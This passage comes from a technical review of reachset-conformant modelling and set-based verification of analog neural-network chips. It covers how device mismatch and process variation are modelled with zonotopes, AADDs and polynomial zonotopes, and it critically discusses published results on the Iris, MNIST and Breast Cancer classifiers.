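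The improved check looks at the set from many directions, not just along the axes. For a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, g₂, …, a reading y with an error of at most ε is a counterexample if some direction d of length 1 satisfies

|d·(y − c)| > |d·g₁| + |d·g₂| + … + ε.

The right-hand side without ε is how far the zonotope extends from its centre in direction d. The line segment has centre (2, 3) and one generator, (1, 1). In the direction (1, −1)/√2, the segment has no width, while the point (1, 4) is about 1.41 from the centre. The check therefore rejects this point unless the error could be that large.

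Roehm and colleagues tried this on a similar pair of car models, using 600 directions instead of the box check's six. They varied the sizes of two of the simple model's disturbances and refuted many more combinations of sizes than before. They also tried to reduce the number of tests. From 5,000 random manoeuvres, an algorithm chose four that together covered at least 96% of the states the simple model could reach across all 5,000. These four were good at exposing faults, but one set of four manoeuvres picked at random did better.

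Three years later, *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the many competing conformance relations and advised on choosing among them. An earlier version of the survey, included in a report by Rausch and Oehlerking, recommends the most permissive relation that still carries over the properties of interest. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) added the data-driven check to the CORA software, and Lützow and Althoff extended the fitting of conformant models to systems whose equations are partly or fully unknown.

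### Assuming the error bound or finding it

An older approach, bounded-error identification, also uses sets. It starts with an assumed limit ε on the difference between the model's output and the measurement, then finds all parameter values that fit every measurement to within ε.

Suppose y = wx, and two measurements at x = 1 give 0.49 and 0.53. If we assume an error limit of ε = 0.01, w must lie in [0.48, 0.50] to fit the first measurement and in [0.52, 0.54] to fit the second, so no weight fits both. If we assume ε = 0.1, every weight in [0.43, 0.59] fits both, which is a wide range for two readings that differ by 0.04. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such a limit is rarely easy to justify in advance.

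Reachset-conformant identification finds the bounds from the data instead. If we attribute all of the variation to the weight, the smallest interval that reproduces both measurements is [0.49, 0.53]. We could also keep the weight at 0.51 and add an error between -0.02 and 0.02 to the output. Both models conform and give the same reachable set at x = 1, but at x = 2 the first gives [0.98, 1.06] and the second [1.00, 1.04]. We can't determine which is right from measurements at x = 1, so we still have to either measure at other inputs or decide where the uncertainty enters the model.

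More data has opposite effects in the two approaches. In bounded-error identification, each new measurement can only rule out parameter values, so the set of possible values shrinks or stays the same. This makes sense if there is one true weight to find. In reachset-conformant identification, the model must also cover each new measurement, so the smallest conformant interval grows or stays the same. This suits a batch of chips, where one chip's true weight may be 0.49 and another's 0.53.

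If a manufacturer can guarantee that every weight stays between 0.48 and 0.54, this assumed bound has the advantage of covering chips that nobody has measured. The fitted interval [0.49, 0.53] is only known to cover the two measured chips.

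## An analog chip with device mismatch

Analog chips built from the same neural network design each have slightly different weights, and engineers need to know whether the design will work before making any. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues (2025) fit a simple error model to simulations of two neurons and use it to enclose the outputs of whole networks.

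### How the neuron works

On this chip, a current of 50 nanoamperes (nA, billionths of an ampere) represents the number 1. The circuit comes from *Schematic Generation of Programmable Analog Neural Networks for Signal Proccessing* (Aul, Krischker and colleagues, 2021), which describes how to generate such circuits from trained networks.

The currents in the wires that meet at a neuron add up to the weighted sum. A current mirror provides both the ReLU and the weights. It is a group of transistors whose gates, the terminals that control how much current flows, share one voltage. The summed current flows into the first transistor and sets this voltage. The other transistors then carry copies of the current, scaled according to their dimensions. The first transistor blocks negative currents, so the copies are zero when the sum is negative, as ReLU requires.

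Each weight has five output transistors, which scale the current by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Five bits switch them on or off, and their currents add up, so a weight of 0.75 uses the second and third. A sixth bit reverses the current to make the weight negative. The available weights run from −1.9375 to 1.9375 in steps of 0.0625, so the chip stores a trained weight of 0.7 as 0.6875.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues demonstrate the circuit with a network for the exclusive-or function, which should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, it computes

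h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂).

An output current above 25 nA counts as a 1.

### Mismatch between transistors

A current mirror copies a current accurately only if its transistors match. IEEE's *Transistor Mismatch* defines mismatch as a difference in electrical behaviour between two transistors of identical design made side by side on the same chip. It comes from random, microscopic variations in the transistors' dimensions, oxide thickness and doping (the impurities that make silicon conduct). These differ from one transistor to the next, unlike the variation common to a whole chip, which the next section covers.

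The circuit saves power by running its transistors below the threshold voltage at which they normally switch on. In this range, the current grows exponentially with the gate voltage, and mismatch can have an exponentially larger effect, as *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) points out. At room temperature, a threshold difference of one millivolt typically changes the copied current by about 3%, and ten millivolts changes it by about a third.

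Larger transistors match better, but halving the typical threshold difference takes four times the gate area. Even small networks need many transistors. *NNHC*, by Schmalhofer, Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich, describes a program that builds circuits from such cells. A flower classifier with 11 neurons took 14,209 transistors, and a digit classifier with 20 neurons took 393,005.

### One unknown factor per neuron

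Modelling every transistor would make the sets too complicated, so Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues looked at how mismatch affects a neuron as a whole. They ran Monte Carlo simulations of the neuron circuit with random transistor parameters, and the outputs roughly followed a normal distribution. The spread of the outputs grew in proportion to the output current, up to 300 nA, where the circuit saturates. The spread was larger for neurons in the first layer, which use a modified circuit with more transistors to let negative inputs through.

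The model therefore multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by an unknown factor close to 1:

z₁ = (W₁x + b₁)(1 + αε₁)

zₖ = (Wₖ ReLU(zₖ₋₁) + bₖ)(1 + βεₖ), for every later layer k.

Every neuron has its own independent noise symbol ε between −1 and 1. β is smaller than α. This is a restricted form of parameter uncertainty, because multiplying a neuron's sum by a factor is the same as multiplying all its weights and its bias by that factor. A digit classifier with 20 neurons needs only 20 noise symbols.

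The simplification can miss error when currents cancel. When both inputs of the exclusive-or network are 1, the first hidden neuron nominally receives 50 − 50 = 0 nA. The model multiplies this zero by 1 + αε₁, so the result is still zero, with no error. On the chip, however, separate transistors produce the two currents. If one current is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the neuron can receive 60 − 40 = 20 nA.

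More generally, if each weighted input wⱼxⱼ has an independent error of relative size r, the typical error in the sum is

r·√((w₁x₁)² + (w₂x₂)² + …),

while the model's error is proportional to |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b|. The model's error is too small when large positive and negative currents nearly cancel. Simulations of one neuron with one input can't reveal this, but simulations of a whole network can.

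### Fitting α and β

The user first chooses a threshold γ. If y is the average simulated output, the model has to contain the range from y − γ to y + γ. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues express γ in multiples of the standard deviation σ of the simulated outputs. For a normal distribution, γ = σ covers about 68% of the outputs and γ = 3σ about 99.7%. (Their printed formula for σ leaves out the square, without which the deviations from the average would add up to zero.)

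An optimisation method then finds the smallest α and β that achieve this. For example, if γ is 10 nA for a first-layer neuron with an output of 50 nA, α has to be 10/50 = 0.2. If γ is 5 nA for a later neuron with the same output, β has to be 0.1. The paper doesn't report the fitted values, so the examples below use α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

The simulations for the fit involve only two connected neurons and took 75.3 seconds. Any fully connected ReLU network built from the same circuit cells can then use the same α and β.

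Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues call the model conformant once γ is large enough for the model to contain all measurements. This is the data-driven form of conformance from the previous section, with γ as the only adjustable setting.

### Adding the worst-case error to a zonotope

The linear part of each layer and the ReLU work as in the background section. The new step is the multiplication by 1 + βε, where both the sum and the factor are uncertain. A zonotope can't represent the product exactly, so the method adds a box large enough to cover the error.

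Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. After the multiplication it is

z(1 + βε) = z + βzε.

The error βzε is largest in size when ε is −1 or 1 and z is at whichever end of its interval is further from zero. It therefore always lies between −m and m, where

m = β·max(|l|, |u|).

Adding the interval [−m, m] to the neuron's coordinate is sound. It gives the zonotope one new generator of length m per neuron. The first layer works the same way, with α in place of β.

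For the exclusive-or network with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first-layer sums are exactly 1 and −1. With α = 0.2, the first hidden neuron becomes 1 + 0.2ε₁. The second stays negative, so its ReLU outputs zero. The output neuron's sum therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and with β = 0.1 the method adds an error of up to 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The enclosure runs from 0.68 to 1.32, or 34 to 66 nA. This whole range is above the limit of 25 nA, so the output is correct for every allowed mismatch.

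The model's true range is [0.8 × 0.9, 1.2 × 1.1] = [0.72, 1.32]. The computed lower bound is 0.04 too low because the method allows the largest error even when the sum is small.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues' printed formula uses αu instead of α·max(|l|, |u|), so it is sound only if |l| is at most u. If l = −2, u = 1 and α = 0.1, the model can reach −2.2, but the formula gives a lower bound of −2.1.

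This slip is harmless in front of a ReLU. If α is below 1, multiplying a negative sum by 1 + αε leaves it negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero whatever the error. A positive sum is at most u, so an error bound of αu is enough. In a last layer without a ReLU, the slip can make an output's lower bound too high, but only if that bound is negative. A false proof would therefore require the correct class to win even though its lower bound is negative. This is unlikely in a classifier trained to give the correct class a score of about 1, so the slip probably didn't affect the published proofs.

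### Splitting at every ReLU

The second method splits at each ReLU instead of enclosing it, as in the background section. It tracks the cases with an affine arithmetic decision diagram (AADD), a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Each leaf holds an affine form, a zonotope with a single coordinate, such as 1 + 0.2ε₁. The conditions on the path to a leaf determine the noise symbol values for which that leaf applies.

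*Symbolic Execution and Simulation with AADD*, by developers at the German university RPTU, illustrates this with a short program. It starts with a number a between 0 and 100, adds 2 if a is greater than 1, and otherwise subtracts 2. The AADD has two leaves, a + 2 and a − 2. If we ignore the condition, their ranges are [2, 102] and [−2, 98]. Using linear programming to account for the condition narrows them to [3, 102] and [−2, −1].

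For a ReLU with input z, the condition is z ≥ 0. One branch keeps z and the other replaces it with zero, and both are exact. All neurons share the noise symbols, so the condition on one neuron can determine the condition on another. For example, in the background section's network that returns its input, splitting on the sign of x also determines the sign of −x, so the tree has two leaves instead of four.

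The number of leaves can still grow exponentially, so twenty ReLUs could produce about a million. The AADD method also isn't exact for this chip, because it uses the worst-case bound for the multiplication by 1 + βε.

### Results on flowers and digits

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues tested both methods on two classifiers. One identifies the species of an iris from four measurements, and the other reads MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. For comparison, they ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations of the full circuit for each input.

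| | Iris | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | 4, 8, 3 | 196, 10, 10 |
| Test inputs | 75 | 100 |
| Correct without mismatch | 69 (92%) | 87 (87%) |
| Time, circuit simulation | 7,935 s | 162,815 s |
| Time, zonotopes | 0.265 s | 0.763 s |
| Time, AADDs | 0.181 s | 0.444 s |
| Samples enclosed at γ = 1σ, zonotopes | 88.66% | 93.71% |
| Samples enclosed at γ = 1σ, AADDs | 87.83% | 93.69% |
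| Samples enclosed at γ = 3σ, zonotopes | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Samples enclosed at γ = 3σ, AADDs | 99.78% | 99.94% |
| Inputs verified, zonotopes | 59 | 74 |
| Inputs verified, AADDs | 63 | similar to zonotopes |

The simulations took more than two hours for Iris and almost two days for MNIST on a server with 32 processor cores, while the enclosures took less than a second on a home computer. Even with the 75 seconds needed to fit α and β, the zonotope method was about 100 times as fast as simulation for Iris and 2,100 times as fast for MNIST. The fit does not have to be repeated for further networks. The AADDs were faster than the zonotopes, but this is weak evidence that the AADD method itself is faster, because the two programs are written in different programming languages.

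An input counts as verified if the lower bound of the correct class exceeds the upper bound of every other class. Each proof holds for every allowed mismatch, so any Iris chip whose errors stay within the model classifies at least these 63 flowers correctly. For MNIST, the zonotopes verified every correctly classified 2, 5, 6 and 7, but only two of the six correctly classified 4s and four of the eight correctly classified 8s.

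The paper doesn't report which γ these counts use. In one Iris example, the zonotope proves the classification at 1σ but not at 3σ, so if the counts are for 1σ, the verified accuracy at 3σ could be much lower.

It's also unclear why the AADDs verified four more flowers than the zonotopes. Each test input is an exact number, so the first-layer sums are exact. If α is below 1, multiplying them by 1 + αε never changes their sign, so neither method should lose precision at the hidden layer's ReLUs. The software may apply the first-layer errors to the weighted inputs before summing them, as happens in the circuit. A sum could then change sign, which would give the AADDs an advantage. Applying the errors this way would also fix the problem with cancelling currents.

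As with Weng and colleagues' tolerances, bounding each class's score separately loses some precision. Suppose a hidden neuron's output h lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the scores of two classes are 2h and 1.5h, ignoring the output neurons' own errors. The scores' intervals, [1.6, 2.4] and [1.2, 1.8], overlap, but their difference is 0.5h, which is at least 0.4, so the first class always has the higher score. Computing the difference before bounding it might prove some of the undecided cases with almost no extra computation.

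Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues conclude from the undecided inputs that the circuit needs improvement. That may be true, but an undecided input can also result from a loose enclosure. A simulated chip that misclassifies the input would be better evidence.

### What a 1σ or 3σ enclosure guarantees

At γ = 1σ, each neuron's range covers only 68% of its simulated outputs, but the enclosures for whole networks contained 88% to 94% of the samples. This is because an enclosure allows for all errors shifting the output in the same direction, whereas independent errors mostly cancel. If ten neurons contribute errors of the same typical size, the worst-case sum is ten times that size, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large as that of one error.

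Every proof holds on a chip whose factors all lie within the assumed ranges. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability that a chip meets this condition at 3σ is 0.9973¹¹, or about 97%, for the 11 neurons of the Iris network, and about 95% for the 20 neurons of the MNIST network. At 1σ, the probability is 1.5% for Iris and 0.05% for MNIST. Almost no chip then satisfies the assumption behind the proofs, although a 1σ enclosure may still contain most outputs for any one input.

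Engineers who can accept a few bad chips may prefer to improve average accuracy instead. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, treat analog weight errors as random noise and add it during training. They tested ResNet-18, a much larger network than those above, on photographs from 100 categories. Without noise, its accuracy was 79%. With noise of 0.05 relative to the size of the weights, accuracy was 56% after ordinary training and 71% after training with slightly stronger noise than in the test. These figures are averages over random draws of the noise, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of any particular chip.

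### Does the model conform?

The model doesn't conform at γ = 3σ by Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues' own criterion, although it comes close. In the MNIST test, about 10 of the 100,000 simulated outputs lay outside the zonotopes and about 60 lay outside the AADD enclosures. In the Iris test, about 8 of the 75,000 outputs lay outside the zonotopes and about 165 lay outside the AADD enclosures.

The AADDs leave out more samples because they are tighter. If a sound enclosure excludes a sample, the model can't produce that sample. The roughly 160 Iris samples that lie inside the zonotopes but outside the AADDs are therefore evidence against the model, and the zonotopes include them only because they are looser. As the previous section described, a loose enclosure can make a model appear to conform. However, if the software uses the misprinted error formula, some samples might be excluded because the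 formula makes enclosures too small for some negative outputs.

A larger γ would cover the remaining samples, but further simulations could still produce samples outside the bounds for any fixed γ, because a normal distribution is unbounded. For a single neuron, the chance that 1,000 simulated outputs all lie within 3σ is only about 7%. For a 90% chance of containing all of 100,000 outputs, γ would have to be about 4.9σ. The γ that passes the test therefore depends on how many simulations the engineer runs. A larger γ also widens every enclosure, so the engineer can verify fewer inputs.

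Checking the criterion for a whole network also requires the days of simulation that the method was supposed to replace. An engineer who skips those simulations for a new network has to assume that a fit on two neurons still holds for hundreds of connected cells. Results on the two tested networks suggest that it nearly does, but both networks have only one hidden layer. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in their later work on process variation and call it reachset conformance.

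### Simulated chips in place of real ones

The "measurements" in this test come from Cadence Spectre, a commercial circuit simulator. Carrying a proof over to manufactured chips therefore takes one more inclusion than in the previous section:

real chips' outputs ⊆ simulated outputs ⊆ model's reachable set ⊆ computed enclosure

The last inclusion follows from soundness, and the Monte Carlo samples test the middle one. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues did not test the first because they did not measure any chips.

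Circuit simulations are indirectly connected to real chips, because chip manufacturers measure test devices and supply the resulting statistics to designers. *Analog Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Detecting Chewing Events* (2022) describes 250 Monte Carlo runs that used such statistics and also varied the temperature and supply voltage. The median accuracy was 90%, and mismatch caused most of the variation. To reduce its effect, the paper suggests larger transistors, calibration of each chip, or training that takes mismatch into account.

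But a simulation includes only the effects that its user has modelled. In *Debugging Low Power Analog Neural Networks for Edge Computing*, Schmalhofer, Möller and colleagues list seven sources of error in such circuits. Besides mismatch, these include leakage currents, errors in the supply of bias currents, and parasitics, which are unwanted electrical effects of a chip's physical layout. The neurons also affect one another. When the total current into a ReLU is negative, its input voltage drops, and the cells that feed it no longer deliver the intended currents. A model with an independent factor for each neuron cannot represent this interaction.

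Some of the errors are systematic. *NNHC* reports that a digit classifier with the same layer sizes as the one above was 87% accurate in software, but only 78% accurate in a simulation of its circuit without random variation. The mismatch model is centred on the software network, so its error ranges have to cover these systematic errors as well as the random differences between transistors.

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) compares a finished analog chip with its simulation. It reports ten repeated measurements on each of five randomly selected chips. Each chip's accuracy varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation below 0.14%. The internal voltages differed from the simulated ones by about 18 millivolts on average. That chip computes with capacitors, so we can't infer from these results how accurate simulations of current mirrors are.

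Five chips are also too few to check a 3σ range. If an enclosure contained the outputs of only 90% of all chips, there would still be a 59% chance that five randomly chosen chips all pass. To be 95% confident that the enclosure contains the outputs of at least 99% of chips, an engineer would have to measure 299 randomly chosen chips and find no outputs outside it.

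## An analog chip with process variation

The mismatch model gives every neuron its own error, because mismatch makes neighbouring transistors differ. Manufacturing also shifts all the transistors on a chip together. If the oxide layer is slightly too thick, it is too thick almost everywhere on that chip, so all the weights change at once. In a second study, from May 2026, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues model this process variation for the same neuron circuit and enclose the outputs of four networks.

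### Variation that the whole chip shares

Chip designers divide process variation into global and local parts. *PPAAS* (2025) describes global variation as systematic shifts that affect all devices across a chip or wafer similarly. Local variation is the mismatch from the previous section, which *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) also calls device matching. Real chips have both, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) simulate in *GLOVA* by first drawing a random global shift and then drawing each transistor's parameters around it.

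The usual test for global variation uses "corners", which are extreme combinations such as all transistors fast or all slow. Kim and colleagues, for example, list five process corners, two supply voltages and three temperatures, or 30 combinations. Testing corners takes few simulations, but like Monte Carlo simulation, it leaves the values in between unexamined.

When two weights share the same error, it can cancel in the output. Suppose a neuron subtracts one input from another, both inputs are 1, and each weight is nominally 1 but may be off by 10%. If the errors are independent, the result can be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. If both weights equal the same unknown φ, the result is always φ − φ = 0.

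Shared errors also don't average out, whereas independent errors mostly do. If a neuron adds ten such inputs and each weight has a standard deviation of 3%, the sum has a standard deviation of 3% if the error is shared, but only about 1% if the errors are independent. A shared error therefore comes close to the worst case much more often than independent errors do.

An error shared by all the weights may not change a classifier's predicted class. Suppose every weight in a three-layer ReLU network is multiplied by the same positive φ and there are no biases. Since ReLU(φz) = φ·ReLU(z), every output is multiplied by φ³. With φ between 0.9 and 1.1, φ³ ranges from 0.729 to 1.331, so the class scores change in size but keep their order. A method that does not track that the weights share φ may be unable to prove that the order is preserved.

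### From over 50 parameters to three

The simulator describes the neuron's transistors with more than 50 process parameters. A set with that many unknowns would become unmanageable because they are multiplied together from layer to layer. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues therefore ran Monte Carlo simulations of a single neuron and calculated how much each parameter contributed to the variance of the output current. Two parameters, φ₁ and φ₂, dominated. Both affect the threshold voltage of the chip's NMOS transistors by changing their surface potential, but have a negligible effect on its PMOS transistors.

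Both parameters are normally distributed with a nominal value of 1 and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Their domains are intervals such as [1 − 3σ₁, 1 + 3σ₁]. A third symbol, φ₃, covers the variation from all remaining parameters.

Parameters that contribute little to the variance can still contribute much of the worst-case error. Suppose the two dominant parameters shift the output with standard deviations of 6 and 3 nA, and 48 others shift it with standard deviations of 0.2 nA each. The dominant two then account for 96% of the variance. But if every parameter is 3σ off in its worst direction, the dominant two shift the output by 27 nA and the other 48 by 28.8 nA. This combination is extremely unlikely, so it is reasonable to give φ₃ a smaller range. That range is then a statistical choice, however, and the guarantee does not cover every possible combination of the original parameters.

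### A cubic for every weight

The mismatch simulations produced roughly normal outputs, but the process simulations produced an irregular distribution that differed from one weight value to the next. This is because each of the 64 settings of a weight's six bits switches on a different group of transistors. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues therefore fitted a separate polynomial to each setting:

w̃ = a₀₀ + a₁₀φ₁ + a₀₁φ₂ + a₂₀φ₁² + a₁₁φ₁φ₂ + a₀₂φ₂² + a₃₀φ₁³ + a₂₁φ₁²φ₂ + a₁₂φ₁φ₂² + a₀₃φ₂³ + φ₃

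Here w̃ is the weight the chip actually applies, and the ten coefficients a come from regression on the simulations. Weights with the same setting in the same kind of layer have the same polynomial, and all weights on a chip share φ₁ and φ₂.

A neuron with a negative input needs a second cubic, because its output on the chip isn't exactly zero and also depends on φ₁ and φ₂. The first layer has its own coefficients because its circuit lets negative inputs through. The biases hardly changed with φ₁ and φ₂, so the model treats them as exact.

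### Polynomial zonotopes

Terms such as φ₁²φ₂ need a polynomial zonotope, the richer kind of set mentioned in the background section. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define it as all points of the form

c + m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

The vectors c, gᵢ and dⱼ are fixed. Each mᵢ is a product of powers of the shared factors α₁, α₂, …, for example α₁ or α₁³α₂. Each βⱼ is an independent factor that appears only once. All α and β lie between −1 and 1. Without products and powers, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

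Every shared factor has an identification number. When two sets contain a factor with the same number, the software treats it as having the same value in both. Adding the sets can then cancel terms, whereas ordinary set addition treats the factors as unrelated.

Take one of Kochdumper and Althoff's examples, the two-dimensional set

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0).

Suppose a point is unsafe if its coordinates add up to 0 or less. The sum of the coordinates is 8 + 2α₁ + 3α₂ + 4α₁³α₂ + β₁, and its smallest value is 2, so the set is safe. An ordinary zonotope has to replace α₁³α₂ with a new free factor. The sum can then fall to 8 − 2 − 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, so the zonotope cannot prove that the set is safe.

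A tiny chip network shows the same effect for uncertain weights. Its input is 1, and one hidden neuron has the weight φ, so it outputs φ. Another has only a bias and outputs exactly 1. The output neuron applies the weights −φ and φ to them, which gives

y = φ − φ², with φ in [0.9, 1.1].

Interval arithmetic puts φ² in [0.81, 1.21], so y lies in [0.9 − 1.21, 1.1 − 0.81] = [−0.31, 0.29]. For the other two methods, we write φ = 1 + 0.1α, which gives φ² = 1 + 0.2α + 0.01α² and

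y = −0.1α − 0.01α².

The polynomial zonotope stores this expression exactly. The expression's largest value is 0.09, at α = −1, and its smallest is −0.11, at α = 1. An ordinary zonotope replaces α² with an independent factor between 0 and 1, so it allows α = −1 and α² = 0 together and returns [−0.11, 0.10].

| Method | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.31, 0.29] |
| Zonotope | [−0.11, 0.10] |
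| Polynomial zonotope (exact) | [−0.11, 0.09] |

Most of the improvement comes from sharing α, which the ordinary zonotope also does. The square matters more when φ varies more. If φ may be off by up to r, with r at most 0.5, the zonotope's upper bound is r, while the true upper bound is r − r². At r = 0.3, these bounds are 0.30 and 0.21.

A set's bounds can be hard to find even when the set is stored exactly. The usual quick method replaces each product or power with its own range, which gives [−0.11, 0.10] again. Splitting α at zero and bounding each half separately lowers the upper bound to 0.0925. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking whether a polynomial zonotope touches an unsafe region is NP-hard, even if every term multiplies only two factors. It also reports that a split can make the enclosure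 worse. In one of its examples, CORA's plot was still far from the true set after an hour of splitting.

### Through the network, layer by layer

The method first multiplies an exact test input by the set of first-layer weights. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues represent a table of uncertain weights with a matrix polynomial zonotope, in which c, gᵢ and dⱼ are tables instead of lists. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff introduced it in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) for networks that process graphs with uncertain connections, and proved that it can represent the product of two such sets exactly. The software multiplies every term of one set by every term of the other, as we did for φ·φ above.

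Next comes the ReLU. For a neuron whose input runs from a negative l to a positive u, the background section's method replaces the ReLU with a straight line plus an error range. Polynomial zonotopes also allow a parabola. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give one that simplifies to

g(z) = u(z − l)²/(u − l)².

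For l = −1 and u = 1, the parabola g(z) is (z + 1)²/4, and ReLU(z) − g(z) lies between −0.25 and 0. The straight line's error range is twice as wide. The parabola becomes less accurate when the interval extends much further on one side of zero than on the other, so Kochdumper and colleagues suggest trying several approximations and keeping the best.

The result is the input set for the next layer, whose weights contain the same φ₁ and φ₂. The method multiplies the two sets, encloses the ReLUs and continues to the output.

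The number of terms grows at every multiplication. In a network with ten hidden neurons, the first layer's output has up to 20 generators, ten from the weight model and one for each ReLU. Multiplying by the second layer's weights, which have ten generators, gives up to 230. Merging terms with identical products leaves 148. The highest power also rises by three with each layer. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues recommend repeatedly replacing some of the terms with a simpler enclosure, which loses some precision.

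### Results for four networks

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues tested four classifiers. The Iris network and the fully connected MNIST network have the same layer sizes as in the mismatch study. The Breast Cancer network has 30 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, and one output with a decision threshold of 0.5. The fourth is a convolutional network (CNN) for MNIST. It slides a single 7 × 7 filter over the image, using the same 49 weights at every position. After the filter come a layer of 64 neurons and an output layer.

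For comparison, they simulated the full circuits 1,000 times per input. The times and percentages below are per input and use 3σ domains.

| Network | Time, circuit simulation | Time, polynomial zonotopes | Samples enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 5,480 s | 9.50 s | 99.08% |
| Iris | 866 s | 1.15 s | 98.01% |
| MNIST | 29,593 s | 1.77 s | 97.77% |
| MNIST CNN | 84,409 s | 3.37 s | 99.51% |

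The new method was about 580 times as fast as simulation for Breast Cancer and 25,000 times as fast for the CNN, even though it ran on a home computer and the simulations ran on a workstation with two 16-core processors. Fitting the polynomials took another 12 minutes. For a single Iris flower, this uses up most of the time saved, because the simulation takes only 14 minutes. But engineers can reuse the polynomials for every input and for other networks built from the same neuron. Simulating 100 inputs to the CNN one after another would take 98 days.

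The next table gives the verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the method proved the classification correct under every allowed parameter value. Iris had 75 test inputs, and each of the others had 100.

| Network | Accuracy without variation | Verified, 1σ | Verified, 2σ | Verified, 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
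| MNIST | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST CNN | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

The Breast Cancer network loses three percentage points up to 2σ and another 68 between 2σ and 3σ. Its fixed threshold may be part of the reason. A shared change in scale can push a single score across a fixed threshold, even though it can leave the order intact when a classifier compares several scores. If φ³ falls to 0.729, as in the three-layer example above, a score of 0.65 drops to 0.47 and the class changes. Some of the decline may also come from looser enclosures, since wider domains increase the errors at every ReLU.

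The paper doesn't separate these two causes, but the existing simulations could help. If a simulated chip within the 3σ domains misclassifies an input, no sound method should verify that input for an accurate model. Counting such inputs would give an upper limit on the verified accuracy, and a verified accuracy far below that limit would suggest conservatism.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues also conclude that convolutional networks are more robust to process variation, because they have far fewer weights. In one plotted example, the CNN's outputs vary much less. But its verified accuracy at 3σ is only 28%, compared with 59% for the fully connected network, and it is also lower at 2σ. The CNN has one more layer and many more neurons, so its enclosures may be looser even if its real outputs vary less. Its high share of enclosed samples fits this explanation, but the table doesn't show that a designer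 can guarantee more with a CNN.

All four networks are small. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say the circuit limits their size because the variation in larger networks becomes too great for useful predictions.

### Was the polynomial necessary?

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues tested whether ordinary zonotopes would have been enough by adapting their mismatch method to process variation and restricting the model to linear terms. They compared the two methods on an Iris flower. The polynomial zonotope proved the classification, but the ordinary zonotope was much larger and crossed the boundary between two classes.

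This shows that the polynomial method can succeed where the linear one fails, but only on one example. The methods also differ in both the fitted model and the type of set, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A linear model fits the simulations less well and needs a larger error range, and an ordinary zonotope can't carry products of shared factors from one layer to the next. Fitting the cubics as before and then enclosing them in zonotopes would show how much of the benefit comes from the sets. Verified accuracies for both methods on all the test inputs would be even more informative.

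### Parameters inside their domains, outputs outside the enclosure

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues call a model reachset conformant if its domains are large enough to contain all measurements. Here, the measurements are again simulations. The models they tested are not conformant, because between 0.5% and 2.2% of the simulated outputs lie outside the 3σ enclosures, with the highest share for MNIST.

The criterion also equates containing the parameter values with containing the system's outputs. The domains do the first, but reachset conformance, as Lützow and colleagues define it, requires the model's reachable sets to do the second. The two are equivalent only if the model computes the exact output from the correct parameters, and a fitted polynomial only approximates it.

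For example, suppose a weight equals eᵗ, where t is a process parameter between −1 and 1. An exponential is a natural choice because these transistors' currents depend exponentially on the threshold voltage. A cubic fitted by least squares over this range gives 2.707 at t = 1, but the true weight is 2.718. The true weight is therefore larger than any the cubic can produce over this range, even though the parameter is inside its domain. Conversely, a chip with a parameter outside its domain may still have outputs inside the enclosure.

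Judging by the published percentages, such model errors probably matter. A normally distributed parameter lies outside its 3σ range 0.27% of the time. At most 0.54% of chips therefore have φ₁ or φ₂ outside its domain, or 0.81% if we allow the same for φ₃. If the model were otherwise exact, a sound enclosure would miss no more than this, apart from random fluctuation. The computed enclosures missed about 0.5% of samples for the CNN and 0.9% for Breast Cancer, which is compatible with the limit, but 2.0% for Iris and 2.2% for MNIST. For those last two networks, more than half of the missed outputs probably came from chips whose parameters were inside their domains.

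Widening the domains of φ₁ and φ₂ would eventually enclose these outputs, but it would lower the verified accuracy and leave the faulty part of the model unchanged. Adding the missing error where it arises would be better. For example, when Lützow and colleagues replace a nonlinear model with a linear one, they bound the error of the replacement and add a separate error set to the model's equations at every time step. For the chip, the equivalent would be a bound on each polynomial's error.

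### One remainder for many weights

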